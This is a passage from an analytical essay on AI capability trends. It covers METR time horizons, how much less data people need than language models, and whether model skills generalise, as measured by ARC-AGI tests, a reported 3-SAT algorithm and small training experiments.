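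Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon on easily checked software to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, but he expected the 90% horizon to be more like hours or days. If the 50% horizon were a working year of 2,000 hours and the 90% horizon were two working days, or 16 hours, k in METR's formula would be about 0.46. A model with a 50% chance of finishing a one-year project would then still have a 26% chance of finishing a ten-year one. Project length would be a weak predictor of whether the model could finish, and something else, such as how good the tests were, would matter more.

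This is also why a 50% horizon is easy to misread. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours. METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Greenblatt likewise says that the 50% comes mostly from differences between tasks, not from luck on each attempt. Someone with a six-week project therefore can't count on a second attempt to get it done, because the model may fail at that project every time.

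A time horizon also does not mean that a model can replace an employee for that long. METR's human times come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew it would probably be faster. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole, not just by automatic scoring.

Greenblatt estimates that horizons on tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work are a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. Together, his figures imply that a model's horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on easily checked software as on the ordinary work of the company that built it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. His numbers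 don't directly contradict Greenblatt's, because he extrapolated the METR-style figures from other benchmarks and used a higher success rate.

Tests on real work also fit this view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. However, work inside a company is often hard to check and also depends on knowing the company's history and people, so these results can't show that the difficulty of checking explains why the models fell short.

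### Easy to check or easy to divide

The main objection to Greenblatt's explanation is that his easily checked tasks are also unusually easy to divide. In the document-conversion example, someone who had never seen the project could pick one failing document, run the old program to learn what should happen, fix the new program in an afternoon and rerun the tests. A long series of such people could probably finish the job without any of them understanding the whole. They would write messy code and make many mistakes that the tests didn't cover, and agents' work tends to have the same faults.

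A fairer measure might therefore be how long each person would have to stay on the project. If it consists of 500 repairs that each take a newcomer four hours, it is a 2,000-hour project by the usual measure, but no worker needs to stay longer than four hours. METR already applies a similar principle when it counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Replacing a program is slightly harder to divide, because one repair can interfere with another.

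Greenblatt accepts much of this. He thinks the horizon might be only a few days by such a measure, if total labour is limited to perhaps 100 times the normal amount. But he also thinks an agent that could match a team whose members each stayed for a week could speed up AI research considerably.

If models do well mainly because their work is easy to check, they should soon manage very long projects of any kind that a program can test. If it matters more that the work is easy to split into parts, they will continue to struggle with projects that require someone to understand the whole design, even when a program can test the result.

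To separate the effect of being easy to check from the effect of being easy to divide, researchers would need tasks that have only one of these properties. Finding a faster algorithm for a well-studied problem is easy to check but may be hard to divide, because a half-finished idea doesn't make the algorithm any faster. Rewriting 1,000 help pages for beginners is easy to divide, but no quick test can show whether a page has become clear. Researchers could also give a software project to a series of people for one day each and measure how much longer it takes than with a permanent team. Or they could divide a project among agents as usual but stop them from running tests.

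The evidence is mixed. In the experiment with rarely used programming languages, the problems were short and could hardly be split into smaller tasks, yet GPT-5.4 solved far more of them when it could run its code without limit. This suggests that checking helps a great deal by itself, although the agent could also save files and reuse earlier work. But when Greenblatt gave agents an AI research task that was hard but easy to check, they made only about a week's progress, which he attributes mainly to their difficulty in finding and choosing good ideas.

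## How large the gap in sample efficiency is

Most people in this debate accept that models need more data than humans do to learn the same thing. Their estimates of how much more range from a few times to several million times, mainly because they count different things.

### Counting words

In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 15 waking hours a day, that comes to 197 million words by age 18. He estimates that a frontier model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

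His figure for people is fairly high. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, says that young children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month. If that rate continued until age 18, the total would be between 22 million and 216 million words. The table shows how many tokens a model gets for each word a person gets.

| Words by age 18 | Model trained on 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion | 200 trillion |
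|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 500,000 | 2 million | 10 million |
| 200 million | 50,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |

The largest training sets that companies have disclosed for open models contain about 40 trillion tokens. Counting words instead of tokens would lower each ratio by about a quarter, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

These ratios compare total words, but the two learners do not end up at the same level. A frontier model finishes training with a working knowledge of law, medicine and dozens of languages, which nobody gets from 200 million words, so the ratios exaggerate the gap. They may understate it for grammar. According to studies cited by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. *Reading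 Without a Reader* (2026) treats all such ratios as rough illustrations, partly because web pages are so different from the way adults talk to children.

### Counting what people see

Children also learn from their senses. Knoche estimates how much visual information reaches a child's brain by the age of 12, correcting an earlier calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Each eye has about 1 million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so Knoche counts them as 1.2 eyes. Over 200 million waking seconds, this gives

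1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 × 200,000,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. The child has therefore received about 15 times as much information as the model. Under LeCun's assumptions the ratio would be about 170, mostly because he assumed that each fibre carries 80 bits a second.

Patel gives a much lower estimate of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for everything a person takes in by adulthood, including through the senses. A total of 100 billion tokens would be about 280 per waking second, whereas Knoche's figure for the eyes alone is equivalent to 3 million. The estimates differ so much because a child's view usually changes little from one second to the next, and nobody knows how much of the repetition to discount. Byrnes points out that a fair count would also include the pictures that companies use to train models.

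Gwern and Byrnes reply that blind and deafblind people reason normally, and Byrnes thinks that more than 99% of sensory data is visual. If so, a blind child receives less than a hundredth of the sensory data a sighted child does, or no more than about a seventh of the information in the text corpus. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that the volume of sensory data does not explain human learning, but weaker evidence that the senses don't matter, since a deafblind child still handles objects and finds out what happens to them.

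Evolution could be another hidden source of data, but the size of the genome limits how much knowledge it can pass on. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. A model with 5 trillion weights takes up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per weight, more than 13,000 times as much. Patel concludes that evolution supplied a good way of learning, including what people find rewarding, and that each person acquires the equivalent of trained weights in one lifetime.

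### Would a much larger model need less data?

Larger models usually need less text to reach the same prediction error, and a brain is much larger than any current model. Patel compares its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, with roughly 5 trillion weights in a frontier model. Nobody knows how many weights a synapse is worth, but Patel uses a scaling law to argue that even if it is about one, a model 20 times larger would not learn as efficiently as a person.

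The law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra error from limited data. The values of E, A, B, a and b come from the fit.

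The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A *compute-optimal* model divides a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the way that gives the lowest error. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and uses 1% less data. The size term shrinks by about a% of its value and the data term grows by about b% of its value. At the best division these two changes cancel, so

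a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + b/a) times the data term.

If the model now becomes infinitely large, the size term disappears. The data term can grow to (1 + b/a) times its old value before the total error is back where it was. Since the data term is proportional to 1/Dᵇ, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

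The original constants were a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which give 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10. He concludes that people must be on a different curve from models, because they seem to need thousands or millions of times less data.

The choice of constants changes the factor little. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 reduce the factor to 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) sets both exponents to 0.353, which also gives 7.1. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model could match Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 190 billion tokens, still some 700 times as much text as a person gets.

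Patel's assumption of compute-optimal training is more doubtful. A ratio of about 20 tokens per weight minimises only the cost of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3, for example, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. For that model, the data saving from infinite size rises to a factor of 55 with the original constants and 166 with the corrected ones. An infinite model would still need between 90 billion and 270 billion tokens, however, because its requirement depends only on the error it has to match.

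The calculation also applies the formula far outside the range of the data it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A person's 200 million words make about 270 million tokens, roughly a twentieth of the smallest amount. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula's predictions become less accurate as the predicted runs get further in computation from the fitted ones. Besiroglu and colleagues had to leave out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, some of which had errors up to 70% higher than models trained with similar amounts of computation. A brain-sized model trained on one person's words would have about 0.000003 tokens per weight.

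*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this error to the assumption that model size and data contribute separately. Its formula adds the two terms as before, then raises the sum to a power, which makes predictions considerably more accurate when a model is very large or very small for its data. The power applies to both terms together, so it cancels out of Patel's calculation. The paper's exponents imply a 2.6- to 8.6-fold saving, which if anything strengthens his conclusion.

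One experiment avoids most of this extrapolation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on just 200 million tokens, close to a person's lifetime of words, with no limit on computation. Enlarging the model and repeating the text eventually made it worse, because it began to memorise. They then penalised large weights up to 30 times more strongly than usual and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best result this approach could achieve with infinitely many, infinitely large models.

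The improvement was larger when they gave an existing model further training in mathematics. Their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion. Later training may therefore waste more data than pretraining does, though even this reduction is far less than a thousandfold.

A more basic problem with the argument is that prediction error is not the same as skill. Knoche notes that language models were already better than people at predicting the next token in 2022. Patel's calculation holds error constant at a level that someone who has read 200 million words cannot match, so it can't show how much less data people need. The calculation does show that increasing model size alone is unlikely to make today's methods anywhere near a thousand times more efficient at learning from text.

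### Learning to drive

Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as practice.

This is about right for Tesla, whose customers have supervised its software for some 10 billion miles of driving. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 333 million hours, or 3,800 times the waking life of a 16-year-old. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, which at the same speed is only 76 times that waking life, though the company also trains on billions of simulated miles.

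Neither figure measures how much data the software needed to learn to drive. Much of the driving probably added little to what it learned, and some was done to test the software. The companies also need a much better driver than a teenager after 20 hours of lessons.

The comparison is even less fair because the car's computer limits the size of the model. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at four bits each, while a brain has around 150 trillion synapses. Knoche thinks this size limit is probably what holds the software back, since both companies already train it in learned simulators.

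Under the scaling law with its original constants, a model one-fifth the compute-optimal size needs 26 times as much data to reach the same error, and a model one-eighth the optimal size needs about 800 times as much. Below about a tenth of the optimal size, no amount of data is enough. These constants come from text and may not hold for driving, but they show that the memory limit alone could account for a very large gap. Byrnes's objection, that no known general algorithm could learn to drive from a teenager's experience, does not depend on the size of the computer.

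### Children get faster as they learn

Frank's study suggests that no single ratio can describe the gap, because children become more efficient as they grow. It uses checklists on which parents marked the words their children could say. The 1,841 children were aged 8 to 36 months and were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese.

Frank treats each word as a bucket that receives a drop whenever the child hears the word. Once the bucket is full, the child knows the word. If the drops stay the same size, the odds that a child says a word (the chance that the child does, divided by the chance that the child doesn't) rise in proportion to age. Frank's model lets the drops grow, so that the odds rise in proportion to

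ageᵏ

where k is 1 if the drops stay the same size and more than 1 if later experience counts for more.

Across the five datasets, k was between 10.6 and 13.3. If a child has a 9% chance of saying "spoon" at 16 months, the chance at 20 months would be 11% with k = 1 and 51% with k = 10.6. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later may learn "ibex" from a handful of mentions.

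Frank also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' equivalent exponent stayed near 1, both during training and across separate models trained on increasing amounts of text. Each increase in data removed about the same proportion of the remaining error, whereas children got more and more from what they heard.

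Some of the children's acceleration may have little to do with how they learn words. Between the ages of one and three they also get better at pronouncing words, remembering things and processing speech quickly, and a parent's checklist can't separate these changes. Frank's evidence is a statistical fit, with no experiment to show what causes the acceleration. Children may learn faster over time because they use the words they know to work out new ones. A small GPT-2 model may have had too little text to start doing the same.

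### Models trained on a child's share of words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to build the best model they can from 10 million or 100 million words. Bazin and colleagues reviewed scores on BLiMP, a grammar test in which a model should assign a higher probability to the correct sentence in each pair. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with about 90% for individual people and 50% for guessing.

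On this test, training on far more text brings little benefit. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) report a score of 84% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The BabyLM winner did slightly better with about 150,000 times less text. But the two studies may have run the test a little differently, and the winner was also trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, which seems to help with grammar.

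The small models resemble children much less on rarer constructions. They score barely above chance on tests of how to form questions, whichever text they train on, up to 100 million words. They also commonly train on the same text up to ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

Renduchintala and Bhatia asked whether such failures came from the models or from their training text. One of their hardest cases involves reflexive pronouns in unusual positions. English allows "It's herself that Anna blamed" but not "It's herself that blamed Anna". They replaced a tiny part of a 100-million-token set of web text with passages containing the construction, then trained a small GPT-2 model on it.

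| Model and training text | Score on this construction |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, 100 million tokens | 37.2% |
| GPT-2, 10 billion tokens | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, more than 15 trillion tokens | 49.6% |
| GPT-2, 100 million tokens, including about 30 examples | 72.3% |
| GPT-2, 100 million tokens, including about 3,000 examples | 78.9% |

Thirty examples did more to teach the model the skill than 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The model saw each example 20 times, but even 600 or so exposures is a tiny number. A huge ratio between training totals can therefore mean that most of the text was irrelevant to the skill. Adding examples helped with eight of the nine constructions the researchers tried, although two of the eight stayed below 50%. Someone also had to notice what was missing and supply it, which is much like the piecemeal work Patel describes.

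Grammar is probably the most favourable subject for a model that only reads. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of what 20 young children heard at home. On a simple grammar test, a GPT-2 model averaged 55% when trained on one family's speech and reached 67% when trained on all the families' speech combined. On tests of everyday knowledge and of which properties things share, it stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

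The combined transcripts held only 2.8 million tokens, about what a child hears in a few months to two years. More varied speech may not solve the problem. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), mixing speech from more children without increasing the total improved models' predictions of new speech more clearly than their grammar. A child who heard the same speech would also have seen the cups and dogs that people were talking about. The models' weak results on everyday knowledge give some support to the idea that sensory experience makes the words children hear more informative, even if no single sense is essential.

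### One bit per attempt

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own practice text, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much human data it needs. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord instead asks how much the model can learn from each token.

One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. During pretraining, each new token can supply up to 16 bits at first, and about 3 bits once the model can guess much of what comes next. An attempt that simply passes or fails supplies at most one bit:

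information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the model's chance of passing. The result is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.81 when it is 25% and only 0.08 when it is 99%, because we then learn little from a pass.

In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens, and perhaps a million on the longest tasks, before it gets a single pass-or-fail result. At 10,000 tokens, it receives at least 30,000 times less information per token than in pretraining. Ord estimates the overall reduction at between 1,000 and 1 million times. A tutor can convey far more than a pass or fail. At 3 bits per token, a ten-word correction holds about 40 bits, and the tutor can use it to show where the mistake was.

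Ord describes this as a limit on what a model could learn, not a measure of what it does learn. Partial credit can provide more than one bit. The information also varies in value, because a model usually benefits from knowing whether it solved a problem but gains little from the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. The inefficiency requires extra computation more than extra human effort, since a model can attempt one problem with an automatic checker thousands of times. Ord suspects that the inefficiency also makes the resulting skills narrower.

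### Teaching people and models the same facts

The comparisons so far either train models from scratch or use tasks that people never do. Han and McClelland ran a fairer test in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* (2025), teaching the same new facts to adults and to pretrained models.

The study used an invented ranking of Einstein, Elvis Presley and three American presidents by skill at chess. Learners saw eight true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as whether Lincoln was better than Presley, and then saw the correct answers. The 72 people went through the statements 20 times. Three open models of about 70 billion weights learned them through *fine-tuning*, further training that changes a model's weights. In a separate test, the same models received the statements and answers in their prompts.

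People took ten rounds on average to get more than 90% right. The fine-tuned models took 35, which makes people 3.5 times as efficient. This ratio is far smaller than those for pretraining, although the researchers' choice of training settings affected how fast the models learned. The later results for people also leave out 18 of the 72 participants, who hadn't learned the statements well enough.

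The fine-tuned models eventually learned the statements perfectly but were worse than people at drawing conclusions from them. A final test included reversed statements and comparisons between people who were not neighbours in the ranking. People got 90% right when Einstein ranked above Presley and 86% when Presley ranked above Einstein. The fine-tuned models got 79% and 73%. They did no better than guessing on reversed statements, so a model that had learned that Lincoln was better than Presley might still accept that Presley was better than Lincoln.

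Many of the people turned the separate statements into a single ranked list without being told to, and they did better than the rest. The model did not make such a list itself, but it answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland put one in its prompt.

With the statements in their prompts, the models needed only two rounds to pass 90%. By this measure they learned five times as fast as people, although they did worse on the final test and had more trouble when Presley outranked Einstein. Frank notes that the ability to learn from a prompt usually appears only after far more text than any child receives, but someone choosing a model for a job may not care, because the developer has already done that training. The choice then depends on how long the new knowledge has to last. Two rounds in the prompt are enough for an afternoon's work, but the model does not retain what it learned without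 the prompt.

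## Whether skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks

Slow learning would matter much less if a model's skills carried over to work it had never practised. A company could then train a model on a few hundred kinds of task and expect it to handle the rest. If skills don't carry over, the company has to train the model one skill at a time, as Patel describes.

Rising scores could mean that models generalise better, or that companies have brought more kinds of task into training. Telling these apart requires testing a model on a task it has certainly not practised, but people outside the company rarely know what its training data contains.

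### Puzzles in an altered alphabet

An easy way to create an unfamiliar task is to change the rules of a familiar one. In one familiar puzzle, abcd becomes abce, and the solver must say what ijkl becomes. Almost everyone answers ijkm, as did the GPT models that Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested for a study that came out in early 2024.

Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet. In one version, b and u swap places, so b follows t. The same rule now turns qrst into qrsb, but a solver that reverts to the ordinary alphabet will answer qrsu. People still did very well on such puzzles, but every GPT model did worse than before, according to Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*.

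Those models had evidently learned the usual alphabet better than the general idea of "the next one along". The result is now out of date, because companies have since begun training models heavily with reinforcement learning. A current model that solves much harder rule-finding puzzles can probably handle a rearranged alphabet, although success on hard puzzles doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. Even in late 2026, Kelly and colleagues found models solving the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered version they were given.

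Mitchell has since pointed out other ways in which a test can overstate a model's ability. According to The Yale Review, GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, so it had probably seen the earlier problems. In 2018, researchers found that a network that detected skin cancer with high accuracy was partly relying on rulers, which often appeared in photographs of malignant growths. A good test of generalisation therefore needs problems that are new to the model and don't allow such shortcuts.

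### What the ARC-AGI tests ask

The ARC-AGI tests are probably the best-known attempt to measure whether skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every enclosed shape, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires knowledge beyond basic ideas about objects and geometry.

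ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the original test's format but required several steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for the original. At least two people with no special training solved each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's contest.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's staff made 135 games, kept 110 of them private and deliberately made those unlike the public ones (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

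The score depends on how many actions a model takes on each level it completes:

level score = (actions a person needed / actions the model needed)²

A model that takes 20 actions on a level where a person needed 10 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the person needed, so a model that finished every level just within that limit would score 4% overall. The best model at launch scored 0.5%. The test gives later levels more weight, and by that weighting the model must have failed at least seven-eighths of it.

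Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's o3 had scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 (Chollet et al., *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% (ARC Prize, *Results*). It also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, although *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives its score on the standard test setup as 70.3%. Where OpenAI released several versions of a model together, the table shows the best one.

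| | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (May 2025) | 3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | – | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 (September 2026) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This is a rare case where people are much cheaper than the model. Astra's runs cost more than $300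 a game, while testers earned about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for finishing it.

### Why the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays from two models that both scored below 1%. Most often, the models identified what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth action, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined the two.

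The models also misidentified new games as familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing the wrong rules. This error resembles slipping back into the ordinary alphabet. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and Opus never recovered from the mistake.

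The replays are some evidence against the common objection that these tests measure perception more than reasoning, because they show that Opus had seen what the keys did. Models do misread pictures, but the frames in ARC-AGI-3 reach them as text. They still have to follow a long series of frames, and finding a shape among 4,096 characters may not be easy either. In the foundation's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with a scaffold that researchers had built for the benchmark, so it could read that game well enough to play it once someone had supplied a strategy. On another game it scored 0% with and without the scaffold, so perception may still have been the problem there.

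Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on how much the model could remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 42 frames at one character per cell. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, using only brief notes and a shrinking record of its moves.

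When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it off, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a setup that suits its own models, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted that general-purpose settings open to all users are fair. ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups. Some of what looked like weak generalisation in July was therefore forgetting caused by the test setup.

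### Adaptation or preparation

A model can also score highly on a test of unfamiliar tasks if its developer has made the tasks familiar. The foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test.

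*ARC-AGI-3* also describes how a company could prepare a model much more thoroughly. A model invents puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the company trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of practice puzzles, the model would have seen nearly everything the private ones might contain. A private puzzle would still be new to the model, but only as 4,617 + 2,385 is new to someone who has practised addition.

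ARC-AGI-2 doesn't seem to require much general ability, since a model presumably too small to do much else has outscored o3 on it. Faisal reports that this model, which has just 76 million weights and was trained from scratch, scored 35.7% in the 2026 contest, more than ten times o3's earlier score.

Preparation can help with the games too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built for the contest from an openly available model, compressed to run on limited hardware. They scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboard. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general-purpose model from the same autumn, scored below 6% on ARC Prize's own ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, although the best general-purpose models did far better. This comparison is only rough because the models and conditions differ.

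But Frieder's agents had largely been given a method for learning. They tested ideas about a game's rules in short bursts of actions, then wrote down which rules they had confirmed, which ideas had failed and which code they could reuse. Their weights did not change in response to the test games. Preparation and adaptation can therefore overlap, since a developer can prepare a model to adapt, and the useful question is how far that ability extends beyond the practised games.

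The strongest evidence of real adaptation comes from GPT-6 Astra's play. It kept notes in a compact shorthand it invented while playing, recording where the controls were and in what order to lengthen or shorten each part of a mechanism. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, added others for combat and for moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. A model that had only memorised solutions would have no use for such notes and programs. The best agents took a similar approach to unfamiliar programming languages, writing Python to generate code they found hard to write directly.

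Marcus (2026), who has long criticised language models, calls this impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but says the key question is how robust the ability is. OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of similar games, and testers couldn't tell from the score. Chollet's rule about fair setups covers the software around a model, which testers can inspect, but they can't inspect the training data.

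In ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted setup even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". This makes it seem more plausible that Astra had heavy practice on similar games, which could explain why it needed so little reasoning. The evidence is weak, however, because Astra could still work things out in its visible replies.

In ARC Prize's results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, at 72.4% and 2.6%. Different setups may explain some of this gap, but it is so large that skill at the puzzles can't be enough by itself for skill at the games. The contrast resembles the one between Sutskever's two students.

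Models began near zero on both newer tests because the foundation designs each new test around what current models can't do. Their low starting scores therefore don't show that skills failed to carry over from the previous test. The time they take to catch up is more informative. The first test lasted about five years. ARC-AGI-2 lasted no more than 16 months before a model passed 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. This acceleration could come from better generalisation or from companies getting faster at making practice material.

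### New results in mathematics

Mathematical discoveries by models rule out the simplest explanation of a high score, that the model had seen the answer in training, because nobody had solved the problems before.

A good example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition involves three variables, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Faster methods exist, but many researchers had assumed that the time needed must still grow exponentially, at least as fast as cⁿ for some c greater than 1. This assumption is called the exponential time hypothesis, and many results in computer science depended on it.

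The exponential time hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. If the exponent grew like the square root of n, for example, four times as many variables would only double it, while with older methods it would quadruple. An unreleased Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input.

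Claude clearly did not copy this from its training text, but finding a new answer is different from doing a new kind of task. A chess program can find moves that nobody has ever played and still be unable to play cards. Mathematics and programming are among the subjects that companies have trained models on most heavily. Mathematics is also easy to check, so a model can try a great many ideas and keep the one that works.

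The discovery is therefore strong evidence that a model's skill can reach far beyond its practice examples within a subject, but much weaker evidence that skill will carry over to a subject the model has practised little. The discovery also fits the foundation's claim in the spring that models can automate any field in which they have enough knowledge and receive exact feedback. According to Faisal, the foundation now sees the same abilities, including planning, memory and exploration, behind the year's mathematical proofs and success on its games. But it is working on ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test whether models can come up with genuinely new ideas.

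### Experiments in which the training is known

All the evidence so far is limited because outsiders don't know which tasks the models were trained on. Researchers can remove this limitation by training their own models.

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained networks of about 40,000 parameters on an invented game. In each round, four weights of different sizes go into five slots, and the network has to predict the probabilities for the next round. The right answer depends only on a hidden switch and on whether the total weight in slot 1 is low, medium or high. A high total turns the switch on, a low total turns it off, and a medium total leaves it unchanged.

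A person who played this game would know how to add up any slot. The networks mostly learned about slot 1. After training, a simple classifier could read slot 1's total from a network's internal state for 97–98% of new boards. Its accuracy on the other slots had fallen from 24–37% before training to 5–10%. When Tsiokos changed the game so that any slot might matter, all five totals became readable, with 88–95% accuracy. The networks had acquired the parts of the skill that their task rewarded. (The information about the unused slots had not entirely gone, since a more flexible classifier could still read about 38% of their totals.)

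A very low average error hid serious mistakes, a small-scale example of jagged capability. On some sequences that Tsiokos constructed, a network's probabilities were wrong by about 25 percentage points. This is the entire difference between the correct predictions with the switch on and with it off, so the network's predictions in effect no longer tracked the switch. A later set of networks misclassified 473 boards, and 433 of those boards had totals close to a boundary between low, medium and high.

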